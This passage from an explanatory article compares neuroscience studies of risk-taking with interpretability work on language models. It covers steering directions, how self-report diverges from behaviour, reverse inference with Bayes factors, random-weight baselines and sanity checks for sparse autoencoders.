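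This correction may remove too much. In both tasks a larger number is also a riskier choice, so an instruction to turn over many cards is partly an instruction to take risks. Having the model state how many cards to leave face down would help separate risk from number size, because the riskier answer would then be the smaller number.

### Reporting caution while taking risks

The directions that change behaviour are nearly perpendicular to those that change self-report. Kocielnik and colleagues removed from the behavioural directions everything they shared with the self-report directions. Afterwards, task instructions kept 97% of their effect on behaviour, and the models' own choices kept 92%.

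Two nearly independent directions should be possible to combine in either sense. The researchers took a behavioural direction B from a model's own choices and a self-report direction S from a description or personality profile, and mixed them:

v = (1 − β)B + βS, or v = (1 − β)B − βS

They varied β from 0.3 to 0.7 and rescaled each mixture to the same length before applying it. With the plus sign, behaviour and self-report moved together as intended in 91% of cases. With the minus sign, they moved in opposite directions in 77% of cases (69% to 89% across the four models). A steered model can therefore give more cautious questionnaire answers while choosing more risk, or the reverse, so those answers are not a reliable guide to its behaviour.

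These percentages reflect only whether each measure went up or down, so a tiny change counts as much as a large one. The researchers also chose directions that strongly affected one measure and barely affected the other, which made opposite movements likely. They left out combinations in which the self-report direction did not work on the questionnaire. Including those combinations lowered the share of opposite movements from 77% to 70.5%.

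Perpendicular directions can still depend on the same later processing. When the researchers removed the twelve surface directions from the model's activations, steering no longer changed self-report as intended. Removing twelve random directions had almost no effect. The surface directions may be needed to turn many internal changes into a rating, whether or not those changes concern risk.

### Correlations across people and directions inside a model

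Measures of risk-taking diverge in both people and models, but the results involve different quantities. The correlations in Frey and colleagues' study measure whether people who report taking more risks than others also take more in a task. The angle between two directions measures how similar they are within a single model, and steering tests how those directions affect that model.

The correlation between what people report about risk and what they choose in a task does not show whether one brain signal controls both. If separate signals control them but some people's upbringing strengthens both signals, reports and choices would be strongly correlated across people. If one signal controls both but the task's scores are mostly noise, the correlation would be close to zero.

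Four models are too few to estimate a correlation reliably. Researchers could match the human studies more closely by giving the same tasks and questionnaires to many models with different training, then checking whether higher self-reported risk-taking goes with riskier choices. In people, they could stimulate a brain region and see whether self-reports and choices change together.

As in the gambling study, perpendicular directions alone are weak evidence of separate signals, because a search cited by Kocielnik and colleagues found hundreds of nearly perpendicular directions that produce the same behaviour. The failure to transfer between the card and balloon tasks is more informative because it concerns what the directions do.

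Similar kinds of measures agree in people and in the models. In people, self-reports correlate better with each other than tasks do. In the models, directions from descriptions and personality profiles often worked on both questionnaires, while directions from choices in one task had little effect in the other. Format may contribute in both cases, since questionnaires resemble each other more than a card game resembles a balloon task. But the models' self-report directions kept about two-thirds of their effect after the researchers removed the surface cues, so wording and format do not seem to explain all of the agreement.

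### Claims from a single task

A result from one task is evidence only about that task until someone tests it on another. In brain studies, researchers can measure the same people in both tasks and check whether activity in one predicts choices in the other. Overlapping group averages are not enough to show that the tasks share a risk signal. In language models, researchers can apply the same direction to a task with different wording, preferably one where the riskier answer is not also the larger number.

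A questionnaire cannot replace these tests. If a bank wanted to know how a model would handle a client's savings, it would need to test the model on investment decisions, because the model's DOSPERT score and its play at a slot machine might not predict them.

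## Whether the signal is used in making the choice

A signal for risk can be easy to read from a brain or a language model and still have no effect on what the person or model chooses. In Preuschoff and colleagues' card game, the variance signal appeared only after the players had bet. Lee and colleagues' readout direction predicted Gemma's bets, but adding it did not reliably change them. To find out whether a choice depends on a signal, researchers have to alter the signal and see whether the choice changes.

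Recording activity just before a decision does not show that the activity influences the decision. Hughes, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Reward circuit local field potential modulations precede risk taking*, recorded from electrodes that 11 people with epilepsy already had in their brains for medical reasons. The patients bet $5 or $20 on whether a hidden card was higher or lower than a visible one. Stronger rhythmic activity in the lateral orbitofrontal cortex and the posterior insula predicted riskier bets. But this activity could be a response to the visible card and have no influence on the bet. The researchers calculated the riskiness of each trial from both the card and the stake, so a signal that followed only the card could have correlated with their measure.

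### Betting after damage to the insula or the vmPFC

*Differential effects of insular and ventromedial prefrontal cortex lesions on risky decision-making* (Clark, Bechara and colleagues, 2008) compared 20 people with damage to the vmPFC, 13 with damage to the insula, 12 with damage elsewhere in the frontal lobes and 41 healthy people. In the task, a computer hides a token in one of ten boxes, some red and some blue. The player guesses the colour of the box and stakes between 5% and 95% of their points on the guess. A bet on red wins 90% of the time when nine boxes are red, and 60% of the time when six are. The odds are always visible, so players don't have to learn them.

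The possible stakes appear one at a time, five seconds apart, rising in half the blocks and falling in the other half. Using both orders separates a taste for risk from impatience. An impatient player accepts an early stake, whether it is low or high, while a player who likes risk chooses a high stake in either order.

The groups were equally good at picking the likelier colour. People with vmPFC damage staked more than the comparison groups at all odds. People with insula damage failed to adjust their stakes to the odds, won fewer points and went bankrupt more often. The researchers measured this adjustment with a score:

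adjustment = 2s₉ + s₈ − s₇ − 2s₆

Here s₉ is the average stake when nine of the ten boxes have the chosen colour, s₈ the average when eight do, and so on. Someone who stakes 80%, 70%, 60% and 50% scores 70. Raising every stake by 15 percentage points leaves the score at 70, which resembles the effect of vmPFC damage. Staking the same amount at all odds gives a score of zero, which is the extreme form of what insula damage does.

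People with insula damage therefore seem to have used information about the odds to guess the colour but not to decide how much to bet. However, a player can pick the likelier colour by noticing which colour is more common, without noticing how much more common it is.

Other results make the difference between the two groups less clear. *The role of dopamine in risk taking* (Clark and Dagher, 2014) notes that the people with insula damage also placed higher bets than healthy people. *Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Patients with Posterior Parietal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Injury* (Studer, Manes and colleagues, 2013) used a roulette game and found that people with vmPFC damage had trouble adjusting their bets too. In *The effects of insula damage*, patients responded less to differences in expected value and took fewer risks than healthy people when they could only gain. Insula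 damage can therefore lead to more risk-taking in one task and less in another, which is hard to explain if the insula simply reduces risk-taking.

The injuries also limit what these studies can establish. In Clark and colleagues' study, the insula damage was on only one side of the brain, often extended into neighbouring cortex, and had happened 16 years earlier on average. The undamaged side may have taken over some of the lost functions.

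### The Iowa Gambling Task

The best-known evidence on vmPFC damage comes from the Iowa Gambling Task, which Antoine Bechara and colleagues introduced in 1994. Players draw cards from four decks without knowing what the decks contain. Two decks offer large wins but occasionally bring losses so large that the player ends up in debt. The other two offer smaller wins but yield a profit overall. Healthy people learn to prefer the profitable decks, while people with vmPFC damage keep choosing the losing ones.

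*Decision making in frontotemporal dementia* describes three explanations that the 1994 study considered. The patients could be too sensitive to reward, insensitive to punishment, or insensitive to later outcomes. To separate these, researchers made a version of the task in which the punishment comes first and the reward later. The good decks have larger immediate punishments but even larger delayed rewards, so someone who cares too much about reward or too little about punishment should do well. The patients still preferred the bad decks, which favours the third explanation.

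But this explanation concerns time, and the task also depends on learning. *Intersection of effort and risk* notes that people could do badly because they have trouble shifting attention, reversing a preference, processing losses or remembering recent cards. The losing decks look better at first, so a player who is slow to change an early preference will seem to like risk. Clark and colleagues' task avoids most of these problems, so the higher bets they found are better evidence that the vmPFC normally makes people more cautious.

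### Switching cells off and on

Experiments on animals allow more control over which part of the brain changes and when. Ishii, Ohara and colleagues (*Inactivating anterior insular cortex reduces risk taking*, 2012) temporarily inactivated the anterior insula in rats and then, for comparison, the neighbouring orbitofrontal cortex. In two gambling tasks, the rats took fewer risks with the insula inactivated and more with the orbitofrontal cortex inactivated. Neither inactivation affected choices that involved no risk, so the rats had not simply lost interest in rewards or the ability to choose.

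The orbitofrontal result roughly agrees with the higher bets after vmPFC damage in people. The insula result is the opposite of what one would expect from Kuhnen and Knutson's scans, in which insula activity preceded a switch from stocks to the bond.

The most detailed experiment is the one in which stimulating accumbens cells that carry the D2 dopamine receptor made rats risk-averse. In *Nucleus accumbens D2R cells signal prior outcomes and control risky decision-making*, Zalocusky, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2016) gave rats a choice between two levers. The safe lever always delivered 50 microlitres of sugar water. The risky lever delivered 10 microlitres 75% of the time and 170 microlitres 25% of the time, so it also averaged 50 microlitres. Before each choice, the rat had to hold its nose in a port for one second.

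The researchers first measured the natural activity of the D2 cells in six rats. During that second, the cells were more active if the risky lever had just paid only 10 microlitres, which the researchers counted as a loss. They were also more active before a safe choice than before a risky one. These two effects are hard to separate because rats often switch to the safe lever after a loss. But the cells still responded to the previous loss on trials where only one lever was available and the rat had no choice to make.

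The researchers then used light to activate the cells during the same second. Rats that usually preferred the risky lever chose it less often, while rats that usually preferred the safe lever did not change. When the light came on in randomly chosen trials, risky choices fell only in those trials. Stimulating the cells when the reward arrived had much less effect, so the effect was specific to the time just before a choice, when the natural signal occurred. Stimulation did not simply make the rats switch levers, because the cautious rats would then have taken more risks.

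Drugs that act on D2 receptors provide related evidence in people. Clark and Dagher cite a survey of more than 3,000 people with Parkinson's disease, in which those taking a dopamine agonist had 2.72 times the odds of a disorder such as compulsive gambling or buying. The gambling usually eases or stops when patients reduce the dose. These drugs make striatal cells with D2 receptors less excitable, so the rat experiment would predict more risk-taking. When Zalocusky and colleagues infused one of the drugs, pramipexole, into the rats' accumbens, the rats took more risks. Infusing it into the orbitofrontal cortex had no effect.

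Other interventions in the accumbens have had different effects. Nachev and colleagues (2015), in *Dynamic risk control by human nucleus accumbens*, found that electrical stimulation there made psychiatric patients take more risk. An electrode affects many types of cell at once, which may be why the result differs from that of stimulating D2 cells alone. Bercovici, Princz-Lebel and colleagues (2018), in *Optogenetic Dissection of Temporal Dynamics of Amygdala-Striatal Interplay during Risk/Reward Decision Making*, cite earlier experiments in which a pathway from the amygdala to the accumbens promoted the choice of larger, riskier rewards. This is hard to reconcile with a simple version of De Martino and colleagues' suggestion that the amygdala holds people back from taking risks.

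### Directions that shifted Gemma's choices

In Gemma 2 9B, the direction that Zhu and colleagues built from the model's own preferences shifted its choices, unlike the one built from risk and safety words. To measure those preferences, they showed Gemma two gambles, kept the one it chose and replaced the other with a random new gamble for the next choice. Suppose π(z) is how much Gemma likes gamble z, and it chooses a new gamble z′ over z with probability:

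P(z′ over z) = π(z′) / (π(z) + π(z′))

Over many rounds, Gemma then holds each gamble in proportion to π. If its preference for one gamble is three times as strong as for another, it picks that gamble 75% of the time when choosing between the two, and in the long run holds it three times as often. The researchers could therefore estimate π by counting how often Gemma held each gamble. They fitted these estimates to Gemma's activations while it judged how appealing each gamble was.

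A third direction, built from Gemma's stated maximum price for each gamble, also shifted choices. The correlation between the two directions based on preferences was −0.63 in layer 1 and 0.64 in layer 41, near the output, so the two methods agree only in later layers.

The test consisted of four choices:

| Gamble | Sure alternative | Expected value of the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning $4,000 | Win $3,000 | +$3,200 |
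| 5% chance of winning $100 | Win $5 | +$5 |
| 80% chance of losing $4,000 | Lose $3,000 | −$3,200 |
| 5% chance of losing $100 | Lose $5 | −$5 |

The gamble has the higher expected value in the first choice and the lower in the third. A direction that only made Gemma follow expected value more closely would increase gambling in the first choice and reduce it in the third, so it would not explain a general shift towards gambling.

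The directions could have changed Gemma's choices by making one answer letter more likely. Gemma answered "A" or "B", and the directions worked best in layer 39 of 42, where adding a direction can affect the next token almost directly. In Zhu and colleagues' example prompt, the gamble is option A, and they do not mention swapping the order of the options in this test. They also picked the best layer using the same four choices and did not compare the directions with random ones.

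The preference-based directions also changed Gemma's risk ratings for 150 activities, such as bungee jumping and cheating in an exam. The ratings were numbers, so a bias towards answering "A" cannot explain the changes. But the word direction changed the ratings too, and when steering towards caution it changed them more than the direction based on prices did. Ratings and choices can therefore respond to different directions, as Kocielnik and colleagues also found. The effect on choices may not extend to other models. Gemma 2 2B always took the gamble, and steering it towards caution made almost no difference.

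### Paper losses and realized losses

A model may also represent something relevant to risk without using it to choose. An investor whose shares have fallen has a paper loss, which becomes a realized loss when the investor sells. People tend to take more risk after a paper loss, perhaps because they could still win the money back, and less after a realized one. In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) looked for this effect in language models.

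They first asked 25 models how much they would bet in their next gambling session, from 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs. The models' answers depended on the type of loss, as people's do, but larger realized losses made the models bet more, whereas they make people bet less.

The researchers then built a direction in layer 18 of Gemma 3 4B from 756 pairs of prompts by subtracting the average activations for paper outcomes from those for realized ones. In new pairs, the realized version scored higher along this direction 91% of the time. For prompts that asked for a bet or an investment, the figure was 81%. The difference between paper and realized outcomes was therefore readable from the activations for prompts where it could have affected the decision.

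Adding the direction did not control the bets. The table shows the changes from the unsteered answers. Positive strengths push towards "realized" and negative ones towards "paper".

| Steering strength | Average change in bet (francs) | Median change |
|---|---|---|
| −50 | +11.8 | 0 |
| +50 | +7.2 | 0 |
| +75 | +8.2 | 0 |
| +100 | +15.2 | 0 |
| +150 | +12.8 | 0 |

Steering the model either way slightly raised the average bet, so the changes probably reflect general disturbance. Walsh and Barkett think the direction tracks the type of loss but has no connection to the part of the computation that sets the bet. They argue that weak steering can't explain the null result, because even a weak push should have opposite effects when reversed. But a push too weak to matter would have no consistent effect either way.

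Another of their tests suggests that the steering may indeed have been weak. They asked Gemma to classify each outcome as realized or paper, and steered it with a closely related direction. Gemma answered "realized" 12% of the time at a strength of −100, 14% without steering and 20% at +100. Steering therefore hardly changed Gemma's classifications, even though the direction was supposed to represent the difference between realized and paper outcomes. Some of the prompts repeated the instructions by mistake, which makes the result less certain.

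Some evidence from outside the steering experiments also suggests that Gemma does not use the signal. Across prompts, bets were 84 francs higher for each standard deviation of the signal, but this fell to 5 francs after Walsh and Barkett controlled for the content of the prompts. Within matched pairs, a larger difference in the signal did not go with a larger difference in the bet. They steered only one layer, and only at the last token, so Gemma might still use the information elsewhere.

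### How a stated risk reaches the decision

Liu and Liu took the opposite approach, starting with a risk that did affect a model's decision and tracing how it reached that decision. They compared company filings that contained a specific risk with versions that replaced it with neutral text. In filings of 2,000 tokens, the risk raised the probability that the model, Qwen3.5-9B-Base, would recommend selling the shares by 3.2 percentage points. In filings of 128,000 tokens, the increase was only 0.4 points, although the model could still answer questions about the risk correctly for all 12 companies.

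The researchers selected 24 sparse-autoencoder features that were more active on sentences about risk than on other sentences. At the passage that described the risk, these features were about 60 times as active as on neutral text in short filings and about 30 times as active in long ones. At the last token before the recommendation, their activity did not differ between the two versions, even in short filings, where the risk did change the recommendation.

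The features were inactive where the model made its decision, although the decision depended on the passage. They were strongly active at the passage, but the decision did not seem to depend on them there either. Removing the part of the activations that these features span changed the recommendation no more than removing a random part of the same size.

The model has two ways to carry information from the passage to the decision. Some layers use attention to read the activations stored for earlier tokens. Others keep a compressed running summary of the text. To test the summary, Liu and Liu ran the model on a filing with the risk and one without it, then swapped only the summaries at the end of the passage.

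| What the model received | Effect on the decision score |
|---|---|
| The risk in both the text and the summary | 0.191 |
| Loss of effect when the summary came from the neutral filing | 0.124 |
| Effect when only the summary came from the filing with the risk | 0.085 |
| Summary from another neutral filing, as a control | 0.008 |

Swapping the summary removed about 65% of the effect in one direction and recreated about 44% in the other. In a separate measurement, blocking all attention to the passage removed an estimated 44% to 48% of the effect. The percentages for the two routes can add up to more than 100% because the routes feed into each other. Blocking only the few attention heads that focused most on the passage had no effect, probably because other heads carried the same information.

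These swaps are strong evidence that the decision depended on the information in the passage. They do not show that this information was specifically about risk, because the alternative text was neutral and the two routes may carry bad news of any kind.

### A language model as a vmPFC patient

The neurologist Antonio Damasio proposed that people with vmPFC damage choose badly because they have lost "somatic markers". In this theory, the vmPFC reactivates bodily feelings from similar past experiences, and these feelings steer people away from bad options. In *The Echo Amplifies the Knowledge*, Glover (2026) tested an analogous idea in Gemma 3 1B, a very small model.

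Glover recorded the model's activations as it read about a past experience, and rebuilt a vector from the 50 sparse-autoencoder features most distinctive of that experience. Adding this "echo" to layer 22 later was meant to act like a returning feeling. The model had to choose between two paths, rather than the four decks of the Iowa Gambling Task. Earlier travellers on the blue path had suffered injuries and delays, while those on the red path had arrived safely. Glover gave the model the echo, a written reminder of these outcomes, both or neither.

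| Condition | Glover's comparison | Chose the red path |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Amnesia | 20% |
| Echo only | Artificial case | 22% |
| Written reminder only | vmPFC patient | 52% |
| Both | Healthy person | 80% |

The model had a strong bias towards blue, which it chose 65% to 100% of the time depending on the wording, and it also favoured the path listed first. This is why it chose well only 20% of the time without help. In a test of different strengths, an echo below 0.15 had no effect on these biases, but an echo of 0.20 raised the share of good choices from 15% to 67%. Glover used 0.20 for the main experiment. At that strength, about half of the model's responses drifted into unrelated stories, and the percentages in the table cover only 40 valid answers per condition.

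The experiment shows that adding a strong vector to the activations can make this model act on a written warning more often. The echo did more than erase the bias towards blue, because otherwise the model would have chosen the red path about half the time with the echo alone. But Glover did not test a random vector or an unrelated emotion in this task, so any sufficiently strong vector might increase the warning's influence.

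Glover concludes that the echo improves decisions only when combined with knowledge. The echo raised the share of good choices by about 27 percentage points with the reminder and by about 2 points without it. The difference between these effects is about 25 points, with a margin of error of about 27 points if the answers were independent, so the conclusion is uncertain.

The comparison with patients is weaker still. The model did not have to learn from wins and losses, and it faced no gamble that loses in the long run. Glover also did not damage the model. The condition that stands for a vmPFC patient is the ordinary model with a reminder in its prompt. A closer test would start with a model that chooses well, remove the features that supposedly act as feelings, and check whether the model can still identify the dangerous path but chooses it anyway.

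### Different causes of the same change in choice

When an intervention makes a person or model gamble more, the part that the researchers changed may have several possible roles. Suppose the choice between a gamble and a sure amount S follows this rule:

log-odds of gambling = c + k × (EV − b × Var − S)

Here c is a general pull towards the gamble, for example because it comes first or is blue. The number k is how closely choices follow value, and b is the risk attitude from the mean-variance rule. Each change leaves a different pattern:

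| Change | Effect on choices |
|---|---|
| Higher c | The same increase in the log-odds for every gamble |
| Lower k | Choices depend less on which option is better |
| Lower b, or a lower internal estimate of variance | A larger increase for gambles with more variance |

A lower k could explain why insula damage leads to more risk-taking in some tasks and less in others. If choices depend less on value, people will take more bad gambles and turn down more good ones, even if they like risk as much as before. In Gemma, a change in c is the main alternative explanation for Zhu and colleagues' result, and swapping the order of the options would test it.

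Even the right pattern would not show what a component represents. In Zalocusky and colleagues' experiment, the D2 cells responded to recent losses, so stimulating them may have made a rat choose as if it had just lost. The rat would then avoid the risky lever without any change in its attitude to variance. Steering a model could similarly change its bets by changing its estimate of how well things are going.

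Artificially changing a component's activity can also produce an effect that the component does not normally have. Zalocusky and colleagues reduced this problem by first recording the cells' natural activity, then stimulating them at the same moment in the task. For a language model, researchers could record how strongly a direction is active during ordinary choices and keep the steering within that range. If the choices changed only at much higher strengths, as in Glover's experiment, the direction could be used to control the model but might play little part in its normal decisions.

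## When a feature's label justifies a psychological claim

Suppose a feature labelled "risk-taking" becomes active just before a language model makes a large bet. Concluding from this that the model was in the mood to gamble would be what neuroscientists call reverse inference, which means inferring a mental process from observed activity. Neuroscientists have a standard way to calculate how strongly such an observation supports the conclusion, and it works for features too.

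### Reasoning backwards from activity

Poldrack, in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006), set out the reasoning he found in many brain-imaging papers. Applied to the insula, it goes like this:

1. In this study, the anterior insula was active while people considered a gamble.
2. In other studies, the anterior insula was active when people felt anxious.
3. So the people considering the gamble felt anxious.

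The conclusion does not follow, because something other than anxiety could have activated the insula. In one of Poldrack's real examples, people's dorsal striatum became active when they punished a cheating partner, and the researchers inferred that punishing the partner was rewarding. Poldrack (2008) later noted that reverse inference was particularly common in newer fields such as neuroeconomics, where researchers often don't know which basic processes a task involves.

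Poldrack did not want to ban reverse inference, which can suggest good hypotheses. He treated it as a matter of probability and used Bayes' rule:

P(process | activity) = P(activity | process) × P(process) / [P(activity | process) × P(process) + P(activity | no process) × P(no process)]

P(process) is the prior, the probability we assign to the process before looking at the scan. Suppose 10% of all tasks involve risk, and a region is active in 60% of those tasks and 20% of the others. Out of 100 tasks, the region is active in 6 of the 10 that involve risk and 18 of the 90 that don't. So if the region is active, the probability that the task involves risk is 6/24, or 25%.

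The Bayes factor, here 60/20 = 3, measures the strength of the evidence separately from the prior. Multiplying the prior odds of 1:9 by 3 gives posterior odds of 3:9. By convention, a Bayes factor from 1 to 3 is weak evidence, from 3 to 10 moderate, and above 10 strong.

Poldrack estimated a Bayes factor for Broca's area, a left frontal region long linked to language. In a database of published experiments, part of this area was active in 166 of 869 comparisons involving language (19%) and in 199 of 2,353 others (8%). The Bayes factor is 2.3, so activity there raises the probability that a task involves language from a prior of 50% to only 69%. Pessoa (2014), in *Understanding brain networks and brain organization*, points out that the historical link with language made this a favourable case. He argues that most regions take part in many functions and that most functions involve many regions.

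### How often the insula is active

The answer for the anterior insula depends heavily on how often it is active during tasks that don't involve the process. Throughout the table, the region is active in 60% of tasks that do involve it.

| Prior | Active in 5% of other tasks | Active in 20% | Active in 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57% | 25% | 14% |
| 50% | 92% | 75% | 60% |

Clark and Dagher say the insula is often active in imaging experiments, but give no percentage. They cite work linking parts of it to taste, social emotion, higher cognition, pain and bodily sensation. They also reproduce a meta-analysis of 206 fMRI studies in which the anterior insula responded to both good and bad outcomes, which suggests that its activity reflects how arousing or important something is. These findings make the right-hand columns more realistic than the left-hand one, and they make insula activity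 alone poor evidence of anxiety or risk aversion.

The prior is easy to overlook. *Neurosynth*, a widely used database of imaging results, has a tool that estimates which mental processes go with activity in a region. *Systems-level decoding reveals the cognitive and behavioral profile* explains that researchers using this tool set the prior for every term to 50% so that they can compare common and rare terms fairly. When a task includes a coin toss, researchers know without a scan that it involves risk. They usually use reverse inference for a process the experiment was not designed to produce, such as anxiety, and a 50% prior is too high for such a process.

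*When fixing problems kills personal development* calls it too pessimistic to conclude from Poldrack's critique that every reverse inference is invalid, as some neuroscientists did. It accepts that some well-known inferences were wrong. For years, researchers took activity in the anterior cingulate cortex as a sign of conflict between responses, until others showed that effort activates the same area without conflict.

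Researchers can strengthen an inference by examining a smaller region, using a task that makes the process more likely, or adding evidence from behaviour. Smaller regions are often more selective. For Broca's area, Poldrack's Bayes factor was 4.5 for a cube 4 millimetres wide and 1.7 for one 40 millimetres wide. If brain activity and heart rate each gave a Bayes factor of 3 for anxiety, together they would multiply the odds by 9 and raise a prior of 10% to 50%. The factors can be multiplied only if the two measures are independent apart from their connection with anxiety. If a loud noise affected both, multiplying would overstate the combined evidence.

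### The same calculation for a feature

In the original version of the gambling study, Llama went bankrupt in 211 of 6,400 games, or 3.3%. Suppose a feature is active near the end of 80% of the bankrupt games and 30% of the games that Llama chose to stop.

| | Bankrupt | Stopped | Share bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature active | 169 | 1,857 | 8.3% |
| Feature inactive | 42 | 4,332 | 1.0% |

Bankruptcy is about eight times as common when the feature is active, but 11 out of 12 games in which it is active end safely. For bankruptcy to be more likely than not in these games, the feature would have to be active in fewer than 3% of the stopped games.

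The result also applies only to games with a similar base rate of bankruptcy. In the current version of the study, Llama went bankrupt in 72% of the games in which it chose its own bets. If the feature were still active in 80% of the games that ended in bankruptcy and 30% of those that didn't, the chance of bankruptcy when it was active would be 87%. The feature would be no better at distinguishing the two kinds of game, because its Bayes factor would still be 2.7.

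Many of the features labeled "risky" in the study could be much weaker than this. The cutoff was a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between the group averages. If a feature at that cutoff had activity that followed a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, its activity would be above the midpoint between the averages in 56% of bankrupt games and 44% of stopped games. Activity above the midpoint would then have a Bayes factor of only 1.3 and would raise the probability of bankruptcy from 3.3% to 4.2%. Real features are usually inactive and do not follow a bell curve, so this is only a rough guide.

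How selective a feature seems also depends on which cases researchers count as false alarms. A feature that responds to casino vocabulary might be active on only 3 in 10,000 tokens of ordinary text, but it will be active in every slot-machine game, whether the play is reckless or careful. Its activity is therefore strong evidence that the text is about gambling, but it doesn't help predict whether the next bet will be reckless.

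Even a perfectly selective feature label would leave a gap that Poldrack's argument does not have, because the second premise for a feature is usually about text that discusses risk, whereas in brain imaging it is about people who were anxious. To support a claim about a model's disposition, researchers would need comparison cases in which the model itself took risks, and they would have to identify these from its choices.

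### The dead salmon and the untrained network

A label can also come from chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recounts a 2009 study in which Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The researchers deliberately did not correct for the number of tests, and a standard analysis found voxels in the salmon's brain whose signal seemed to follow the task. If a scan has 50,000 voxels and none contains a real signal, about 50 will still pass a threshold of p < 0.001.

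A search through a sparse autoencoder has the same problem. With 131,000 features, about 131 would pass that threshold by chance. The simplest correction divides the overall limit by the number of tests, so 0.05 becomes about 0.0000004 for each feature.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a similar demonstration with BERT, an early language model from Google. The researchers set all of its weights to random values, so it had learned nothing, and gave it 300 sentences from film reviews. Some patterns in its activations still correlated with whether the review was positive or negative, and a simple probe predicted which it was with some success. The correlations were weak, and correcting for multiple tests would remove them.

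A probe can learn to tell positive reviews from negative ones using an untrained network with random weights, which has no concept of sentiment. The network still turns "wonderful" and "dreadful" into different vectors, and its layers scramble this difference without erasing it. In the same way, a probe might recover the variance of a gamble from an untrained network, because the prompt states the odds and the prizes.

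The paper distinguishes four ways in which an explanation can fail. The examples here apply them to risk.

| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Estimation error | A "risk" feature stands out in one sample of games but not in the next |
| Misspecification | Researchers look for one risk direction, but no single direction describes the model's behaviour well |
| Non-identifiability | Two incompatible accounts of how the model avoids risk fit the data equally well |
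| Measuring something other than the claim | A probe can read variance, and researchers report that the model uses variance |

Better statistics help with the first failure, but they cannot fix the third. Suppose a model copies a warning from its prompt into two places, A and B, and refuses a bet if it finds the warning in either. If a researcher erases B, the model still refuses, so A seems to fully explain the refusal. Erasing A instead makes B seem to be the full explanation. Choosing the smallest circuit does not help, because both are equally small. The researcher can test both places by using a prompt with no warning and inserting the warning into A and B separately. The model refuses the bet each time, so both places matter.

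### Comparing a model with random copies of itself

To guard against artefacts like the one in BERT, the paper recommends running the whole analysis again on copies of the network with random weights. If B is the number of random copies, the p-value is:

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well as the real model) / (B + 1)

With 20 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 0.048, and with 100 it is 0.0099.

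The researchers tried this with probes for three kinds of information, using 100 random copies each time. For sentiment in BERT, every layer of the trained model beat guessing by a wide margin, but no layer did significantly better than the random copies. For parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only the middle layers did significantly better than the copies. The third test looked for the locations of places in a small model, Pythia-160m, using copies that kept the trained word vectors and had random weights only in the later layers. The word vectors alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude, and passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained model's final layers did clearly better than the random ones.

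A probe that fails this test may still have found information that the model uses. For example, much of the information a model uses about parts of speech is already in the words, so the model doesn't have to compute it again. The test measures what training added beyond the input. A probe must therefore pass it to support the claim that a model has learned to represent risk, but not the weaker claim that the odds are present somewhere in the model's activations.

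Besides using a model with random weights as a comparison, researchers can shuffle the labels (for example, by randomly reassigning which games ended in bankruptcy), rotate the activations at random, or use a version of the model from early in its training. Several of these need at most one extra run of the model. The paper exempts exploratory work, which aims to find hypotheses to test later. A researcher can therefore browse features for anything related to risk without a random network, but needs one to report that a model has a risk feature.

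### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) may not learn the features that the model uses. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this on artificial data whose true features they knew. These features were 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, and each data point was the sum of about 20 of them. Some directions appeared far more often than others, as concepts do in real text. They then trained four kinds of SAE on the data, each with exactly 3,200 features.

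All four designs accounted for about 71% of the variance in the data, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, and almost all of those were among the most common. The fourth, TopK, which allows a fixed number of features to be active at a time, recovered 43%. In an easier version where every direction was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while one of the other designs recovered 3 out of 3,200.

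This is a particular worry for risk because words such as "risk" and "danger" are common in training text, while gambles with stated odds and prizes are rare. If SAEs trained on real models behave like those trained on artificial data, they would probably miss a direction for variance, so failing to find one would be weak evidence that the model lacks it. However, the artificial directions appeared independently of each other, unlike concepts in real text.

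Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on activations from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, and compared them with versions in which some parts stayed random. In one version, the decoder's directions stayed at their random starting values. In another, each direction could move up to about 37 degrees from where it started. In a third, the encoder's weights stayed random, so chance largely determined when each feature was active. The table compares ordinary SAEs with the best of these versions.

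| Test | Trained SAE | Partly random SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Can a language model label the features? | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Can one feature identify a concept? | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Can features be used to edit a fact cleanly? | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The labelling test resembles how features are named on public websites. A language model read up to 15 passages that strongly activated a feature and wrote a description. A second copy then used the description to predict which of 100 new passages would activate the feature. Partly random SAEs also had features with sensible-looking labels, such as one for words expressing kindness. A convincing label is therefore weak evidence that a feature is part of how the model works.

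The partly random SAE that came closest to trained SAEs on labelling had a fully trained encoder, so it could still learn when each feature should be active. With a random encoder, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7. Trained SAEs were also significantly better at identifying concepts in 21 of 30 comparisons and at editing facts in 20 of 30, though the differences were often small. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests and do not conclude that SAEs are useless.

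*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) found problems with the tests too. When Chanin repeated the one-feature test on a single SAE with different random seeds, the scores varied so much that a difference between two single runs had to exceed 0.035 to be reliable. The 0.03 difference in the table is about that size. On two other standard tests, SAEs could score worse the longer they trained. The most reliable test used 113 datasets instead of 5, and it might separate trained SAEs from partly random ones more clearly.

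Newer SAE designs are one possible answer, but the evidence for them is limited so far. The designs that did badly on the artificial data were already among the best available. TopK's advantage on that data did not carry over to Gemma, where its partly random versions again performed nearly as well as the trained version.

### Neurons as an alternative to features

Other researchers argue that sparse autoencoders are often unnecessary because a model's own neurons are clear enough. A neuron here is a unit in the middle of a layer's MLP, the part of the layer that processes each token separately, and it adds a fixed vector to the residual stream in proportion to its activity. (The "value neurons" and "dopamine neurons" were single numbers in the residual stream.) The usual objection is that one neuron responds to many unrelated things. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) still took this view in August,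 in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*.

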